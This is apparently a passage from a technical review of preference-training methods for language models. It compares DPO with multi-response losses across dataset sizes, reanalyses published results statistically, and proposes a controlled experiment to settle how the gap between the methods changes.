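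No single rule is best in all these studies, but trying two or three requires only extra training runs once the scores exist. A multi-response method should have to beat the strongest of them.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Convert "group size", "list size" or "number of negatives" to K, the total number of responses per prompt.
2. Find out how the authors chose the pair. If they used a random pair and had scores, expect a best-worst pair to remove much of the gain.
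3. Check that DPO used the same prompts, responses and labels. Footnotes sometimes reveal that the baseline scores come from another paper.
4. Look for the new loss at K = 2. If it should equal DPO there but scores higher, something other than the extra responses is helping, such as the treatment of ties or an added penalty.
5. If the baseline uses all pairs, credit any gain to the loss and not to the extra responses.
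6. Count the values of β, learning rates and checkpoints that each method had. When K varies, check whether β was tuned again.
7. See whether both runs had the same number of steps or the same training time, and how many prompts each could use after removing ties.
8. Compare the gain with the variation between seeds. Without repeated runs, treat a lead of less than a point on a benchmark average as unproven.
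9. Look at the separate benchmarks. A higher average may come from one subject, or from one test with a few dozen questions.
10. Check whether the judge that labelled the training data also chose the checkpoint or scored the final answers.

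## How the gap changes with dataset size

The belief that extra responses help most when data are scarce is based mainly on one experiment. Gwon and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and with Multi-DPO on three datasets of different sizes and concluded that the advantage of Multi-DPO was "particularly pronounced when the dataset size was small".

### Three datasets, six training runs

The researchers started from Orca DPO pairs, a public dataset of about 13,000 prompts, each with one preferred and one dispreferred response. The prompts cover translation, writing, summarising, common sense and mathematical reasoning, but not programming. To get more data, the researchers showed each prompt to GPT-3.5-turbo three times, each time asking for a new one in a similar format. Removing about 2,000 very short results left 37,000 new prompts.

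GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-SFT 7B, the model to be trained, each wrote two responses to every new prompt. An existing reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, ranked all four responses by score. DPO trained on the best and worst responses, while Multi-DPO trained on all four, putting a weighted sum of their implicit rewards into one sigmoid.

The original prompts came with only two responses each. DPO trained on those two, and Multi-DPO trained on the same two plus two newly generated responses. A third dataset combined the old and new prompts.

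All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and made three passes over the data on a single GPU.

| Prompts | Source | Updates | Time, DPO | Time, Multi-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | Orca | 2,400 | 10 h 17 min | 18 h 42 min |
| 37,000 | Generated | 6,500 | 23 h 12 min | 38 h 23 min |
| 50,000 | Both | 9,000 | 31 h 53 min | 61 h 27 min |

The AlpacaEval results are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

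| Benchmark | Prompts | DPO | Multi-DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 13,000 | 4.31 | 8.40 | +4.09 |
| | 37,000 | 12.96 | 14.49 | +1.53 |
| | 50,000 | 12.36 | 12.50 | +0.14 |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 13,000 | 41.22 | 69.32 | +28.10 |
| | 37,000 | 79.23 | 79.85 | +0.62 |
| | 50,000 | 77.49 | 79.48 | +1.99 |
| MT-Bench | 13,000 | 6.09 | 6.76 | +0.67 |
| | 37,000 | 7.04 | 6.96 | −0.08 |
| | 50,000 | 6.83 | 7.00 | +0.17 |

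The gap is largest at 13,000 prompts on all three benchmarks. It shrinks steadily as the dataset grows only on AlpacaEval 2. On the other two, it almost vanishes at 37,000 prompts, where DPO is ahead on MT-Bench, and then widens a little at 50,000.

Gwon and colleagues point out that the choice of dataset made more difference than the choice of loss. DPO on the 37,000 generated prompts scored 4.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Multi-DPO on the 13,000 original ones, and took only about a quarter more training time. However, it needed about 148,000 generated responses, compared with 26,000 for Multi-DPO.

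### Which gaps are larger than chance

If the two models' results on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are independent, the standard error of the gap between win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{805}}.$$

On AlpacaEval 2, the gap is 1.2 points at 13,000 prompts, 1.7 at 37,000 and 1.6 at 50,000. Only the gap at 13,000 prompts is clearly different from zero, at more than three standard errors.

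These results do not yet show that the gap shrank as the dataset grew. The gap at 13,000 prompts is 2.6 points larger than at 37,000 (standard error 2.1) and 3.9 points larger than at 50,000 (standard error 2.0). If the true gap were about 2.4 points at all three sizes, results at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because all the models answered the same instructions and tend to do worse on the same ones.

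On AlpacaEval 1, the gap fell by 27.5 points between 13,000 and 37,000 prompts, with a standard error of 3.1, which is too large a fall to attribute to chance. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, the standard error of each gap is about 0.4, and even the largest gap, 0.67, could be due to chance.

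All these figures account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Each of the six models comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed could give a different score.

### What else changed at 13,000 prompts

Dataset size may not be the cause of the drop on AlpacaEval 1. At 37,000 prompts, DPO's pair came from the same four responses that Multi-DPO used, but at 13,000 prompts, Multi-DPO had two responses per prompt that were never available to DPO. If the reward model re-ranked all four, Multi-DPO's labels also came from a different judge.

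New responses could easily account for a gap of this size. Switching from the original data to the generated data raised DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7 points, twice the gap between the two losses. That increase combines the effects of more prompts, different prompts, new responses and new labels. Gwon and colleagues suspect that the original data are of lower quality, because adding them to the generated data lowered both methods' scores on both versions of AlpacaEval.

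The choice of judge may also have contributed. GPT-4-turbo judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote half of the generated responses. Gwon and colleagues note that language models tend to favour text like their own, and they use this to explain why the combined dataset did worse than expected. The same bias could also affect the comparison at 13,000 prompts if some of Multi-DPO's extra responses came from GPT-3.5-turbo.

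The number of updates also rose from 2,400 to 9,000 as the number of prompts grew. The learning rate was 1e-6, which is low for LoRA, so the shortest runs may have stopped before the model had learned all it could from the data. If Multi-DPO's only advantage is that it learns faster per update, it would lead in a short run and lose that lead in a longer one, even on the same prompts.

Only the comparison at 37,000 prompts used the same responses and labels for both methods throughout. In that comparison, Multi-DPO scored 1.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, 0.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 1 and 0.08 points lower on MT-Bench. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

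### If pairs only carry less information

A simple model shows how the gap should behave if the only disadvantage of pairs is that they say less about each prompt. As in the earlier comparison of pairs with lists, suppose training has to learn one general preference. The reference model supplies a first guess, whose error has variance τ². Each prompt then gives an estimate with variance v. Combining the guess with N such estimates in the best possible way leaves this share of the original squared error:

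$$\frac{n_0}{N+n_0},\qquad n_0=\frac{v}{\tau^2}.$$

Near an optimum, quality falls roughly in proportion to the squared error. Training on $N$ prompts therefore achieves a share $N/(N+n_0)$ of the possible improvement, where $n_0$ is the number of prompts needed to achieve half of it.

More responses per prompt make each prompt's estimate more precise, which divides $n_0$ by some multiplier m. Pairwise training then needs m times as many prompts to reach the same quality. With b as the variance between prompts, w as the noise in one pair, and a ranking of four worth 3.8 pairs, as before,

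$$m=\frac{b+w}{b+w/3.8}.$$

This is 3.8 if prompts do not differ at all (b = 0), about 1.6 if b = w, and 1.2 if b = 3w. The gap between the two methods, as a share of the possible improvement, is

$$\frac{N}{N+n_0/m}-\frac{N}{N+n_0}.$$

For large $N$, the gap is close to $n_0(1-1/m)/N$, so doubling the number of prompts halves it. For very small $N$ the gap is also small, because neither method has moved far from the reference model. The gap is largest at $N=n_0/\sqrt m$.

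The table below assumes that $n_0$ is 2,000 prompts, b = w, and the best possible improvement is 20 points. The last column also assumes a permanent handicap, explained below, that reduces the improvement from pairwise training by 5 per cent.

| Prompts | Improvement, pairs | Improvement, four responses | Gap | Gap with a permanent handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
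| 4,000 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 16,000 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 64,000 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In this example, the gap is widest at about 1,600 prompts, and the absolute gain is smaller at 250 prompts than at 4,000. A developer with a few hundred prompts therefore can't extrapolate from Gwon and colleagues' trend to an even larger gain. The value of $n_0$ varies with the task and the model, and nobody has measured it for these losses.

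### A floor, or a gap that grows

Some disadvantages of pairs persist with more data, such as the way best-worst pairs exaggerate differences in quality. The gap then levels off at a floor, as in the last column of the table. If the exaggeration stretches all the differences by the same factor, raising β can undo it. A floor that disappears when β is tuned separately for each method was therefore only a tuning problem.

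Training on pairs can also have a lower error floor, because Multi-DPO stops correcting mistakes in the middle of a ranking once the best and worst responses are far apart, and adding more prompts does not fix this.

Overfitting would produce the opposite trend. If training on several comparisons per prompt makes the model memorise a few hundred prompts, multi-response training would fall behind on small datasets and catch up as the dataset grows. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in this way until its developers grouped each prompt's comparisons together.

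Gwon and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results fit the prediction that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of prompts. They measured a gap of 4.1 points at 13,000 prompts, so the predicted gap is 1.4 points at 37,000 prompts and 1.1 at 50,000. The measured gaps were 1.5 and 0.1. Because the standard errors are above 1.5 points, many other curves would fit as well.

On AlpacaEval 1, the gap shrank faster than the model above allows. In that model, the gap can fall no faster than 1/N, and a floor would only slow the fall. A gap of 28.1 points at 13,000 prompts should therefore still be at least about 9.9 at 37,000, but it was 0.6, with a standard error of 2.0. Win rates near 80 per cent leave less room for differences, but after conversion to log-odds, which corrects for this, the gap at 37,000 prompts is still about three standard errors too small. Something other than dataset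 size probably widened the gap at 13,000 prompts, and the most obvious candidate is the two extra responses that only Multi-DPO received.

### Other experiments that vary the number of prompts

Only one other known study trained both ways at several dataset sizes. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and MPO on different fractions of the data, and MPO did better at every fraction. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, MPO trained on 25 per cent of the data outperformed DPO trained on 50 per cent. They take this as evidence that, for a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt are better than more prompts.

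MPO trained on four responses for each of about 16,000 prompts (a quarter of UltraFeedback), or about 64,000 responses. DPO trained on the same number using half the dataset. But DPO's pairs came from larger sets of scored responses, so collecting its data took at least twice as many responses. Under the model above, the multiplier would have to be more than 2. Splitting four responses into a top two and a bottom two is worth up to 2.7 pairs, so a multiplier above 2 is possible, but only if prompts differ little from one another.

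The result is encouraging for anyone with few prompts, but the experiment needs repeating. A single AlpacaEval 2 score in this range has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of less than four points between two runs could be due to chance. Most people also wouldn't call 16,000 prompts a small dataset.

Leng and colleagues trained on a much larger dataset of about 146,000 prompts. If the gap shrank as 1/N from Gwon and colleagues' 4.1 points, it would be about 0.4 points at this size. Leng and colleagues found average gains of 0.2 to 1.0 points over the best-worst pair, which was also Gwon and colleagues' baseline for their generated data. The benchmarks, models and K all differ, so this agreement is weak evidence.

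Training on several responses beat training on a random pair by two to three points on the Olmo models, which is harder to reconcile with a gap that vanishes as the dataset grows. Either 146,000 prompts are still too few for tasks such as long maths solutions, or the extra responses provide something that more prompts would not. In the second case, the gain may come from the NLL term, which trained the 7B model to imitate eight preferred responses per prompt in the multi-response runs and one in the DPO runs.

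Intermediate checkpoints from these runs also give a rough comparison for smaller datasets. Each run made a single pass over the data with 128 prompts per step, so a checkpoint after 200 steps had been trained on 25,600 prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, the softmax loss was 1.1 points ahead of the best-worst pair at that stage and 2.1 points behind at the end. On Olmo 3 7B with β = 2, the mean-margin loss was 0.7 points behind after 64,000 prompts and 2.4 points behind after all of them. In both cases, the multi-response loss got worse relative to the pair with more data.

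The decline more likely reflects training too long with an unsuitable β than a shrinking advantage. The all-pairs loss on the 7B model reached its best score at the final step. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished run on fewer prompts, because the learning rate has not yet fallen to its final value.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covers datasets far smaller than any of these. The task is writing sonnets, scored by chrF, a measure of how closely a text's characters match a reference. With one pair for each of 65 prompts, DPO raised the score from 41.46 to 41.74. With five pairs per prompt, 325 in total, no training epoch improved on the starting model. The paper attributes this to the model repeatedly seeing the same prompts with slightly different dispreferred continuations, which over-reinforced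 a narrow set and made training unstable.

This fits the overfitting prediction, though the differences are tiny. The five pairs were also separate training examples, so the model trained on every prompt five times in each pass. A loss that handles all of a prompt's responses in one update might have avoided the problem.

Xie and colleagues use "sparse data" to mean few responses per prompt. All their comparisons use about 64,000 prompts, so they do not show how the gap changes with the number of prompts.

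Experiments on data selection, such as the one by Guo and colleagues with a tenth of UltraFeedback, show why dataset size alone is a poor predictor. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selected 10 per cent of the data, using the gap between implicit rewards to measure difficulty. DPO on that tenth outperformed DPO on the full dataset in 88 per cent of comparisons. If a small dataset is carefully chosen and a large one is not, the effect of quality can hide or even reverse the effect of size.

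### An experiment that would decide the matter

A first step would be to add three runs to Gwon and colleagues' experiment. The first would use DPO on the best and worst of the four responses that Multi-DPO used for each of the 13,000 original prompts. The other two would use DPO and Multi-DPO on a random 13,000 of the generated prompts, which would change the size of that dataset without changing its quality. At the speed they report, the three runs would take only about 32 hours on one GPU. If the large gap disappears in the first run, the extra responses or their labels caused it. If it reappears in the other two, dataset size affects the gap.

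Fully answering how the gap changes with dataset size requires a wider range of sizes. Researchers could draw 16,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts at random from one source. The model to be trained would write eight responses to each training prompt, and one judge would score each response once, preferably on a scale fine enough to avoid ties. Researchers would then train on 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 prompts, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

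| Method | Responses trained on per prompt | Responses collected per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, two responses drawn at random | 2 | 2 |
| DPO, best and worst of four | 2 | 4 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 2 | 8 |
| All-pairs loss, K = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All-pairs loss, K = 8 | 8 | 8 |

The sets of four should be drawn at random from the eight responses, so that the responses are not better on average when K is larger. The all-pairs loss should cover every pair in the ranking. It is then identical to DPO on a random pair when K = 2, and changing K does not also change the loss.

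An experiment that includes best-worst pairs from both four and eight responses separates the benefit of a larger pool from the benefit of training on every response in it. In *DreamBoothDPO* (2025), a study of image generation, pool size mattered even with a pairwise loss. Choosing pairs from four images per prompt instead of ten substantially reduced the gain, but a second round of training made up for using 1,000 prompts instead of 4,000.

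The grid also contains three comparisons with equal numbers of collected responses. Collecting eight responses for each of 250 prompts gives as many responses as collecting two for each of 1,000, and the same holds for 1,000 prompts against 4,000 and 4,000 against 16,000. These comparisons show directly whether a limited budget should go to more responses per prompt or more prompts.

Every method should get the same amount of tuning at every dataset size. Two values of β and either one or three passes over the data give four settings, which should be compared on prompts outside both the training and test sets. The number of passes matters because 250 prompts in batches of 16 give only 16 updates per pass, so a method could appear to need more data when it only needs more updates. All runs should include the same NLL term.

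The chosen setting should then run with at least five seeds, each with its own random draw of training prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, reports the mean and variance over several seeds because results vary from run to run. Results on small datasets depend most on which prompts are drawn, and these runs take little compute, so ten seeds would be better at 250 and 1,000 prompts.

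The tuning and five seeds would take between 650 and 1,150 GPU-hours at about half a second per response, the speed of Gwon and colleagues' runs. Leaving out the largest size would cut that by three quarters but remove the best chance of seeing the gap stop shrinking.

The test has to be more sensitive than AlpacaEval. In the worked example above, the gap falls by 1.4 points between 1,000 and 16,000 prompts, but the corresponding change in Gwon and colleagues' results has a standard error of 2.1 points. Comparing the two trained models' answers directly helps because every prompt then helps distinguish them, whereas a strong common opponent beats both on most prompts. With 2,000 test prompts, the standard error of a head-to-head win rate is about 1.1 points for one pair of runs. Averaging over seeds reduces the error from variation between training runs. The judge should be a different model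 from the one that labelled the training data. Each trained model should also be compared with the starting model, to show how much of the possible improvement it has achieved.

Plotting that improvement against the number of prompts on a logarithmic scale would then separate the explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| DPO on random pairs matches the all-pairs loss at every size if it has a fixed multiple of the prompts | Pairs carry less information, and more prompts can replace extra responses |
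| The lead over random pairs vanishes by 16,000 prompts, but a lead over best-worst pairs remains after tuning β | Choosing the extremes distorts the preferences |
| The all-pairs loss is behind at 250 prompts and ahead at 4,000 | Multi-response training overfits small datasets |
| The lead at small sizes disappears when DPO makes more passes | Multi-response training learns faster per update, and DPO had stopped too early |
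| Best-worst pairs from eight responses match the all-pairs loss with K = 8 at every size | The benefit comes from having more responses to choose from, not from training on all of them |
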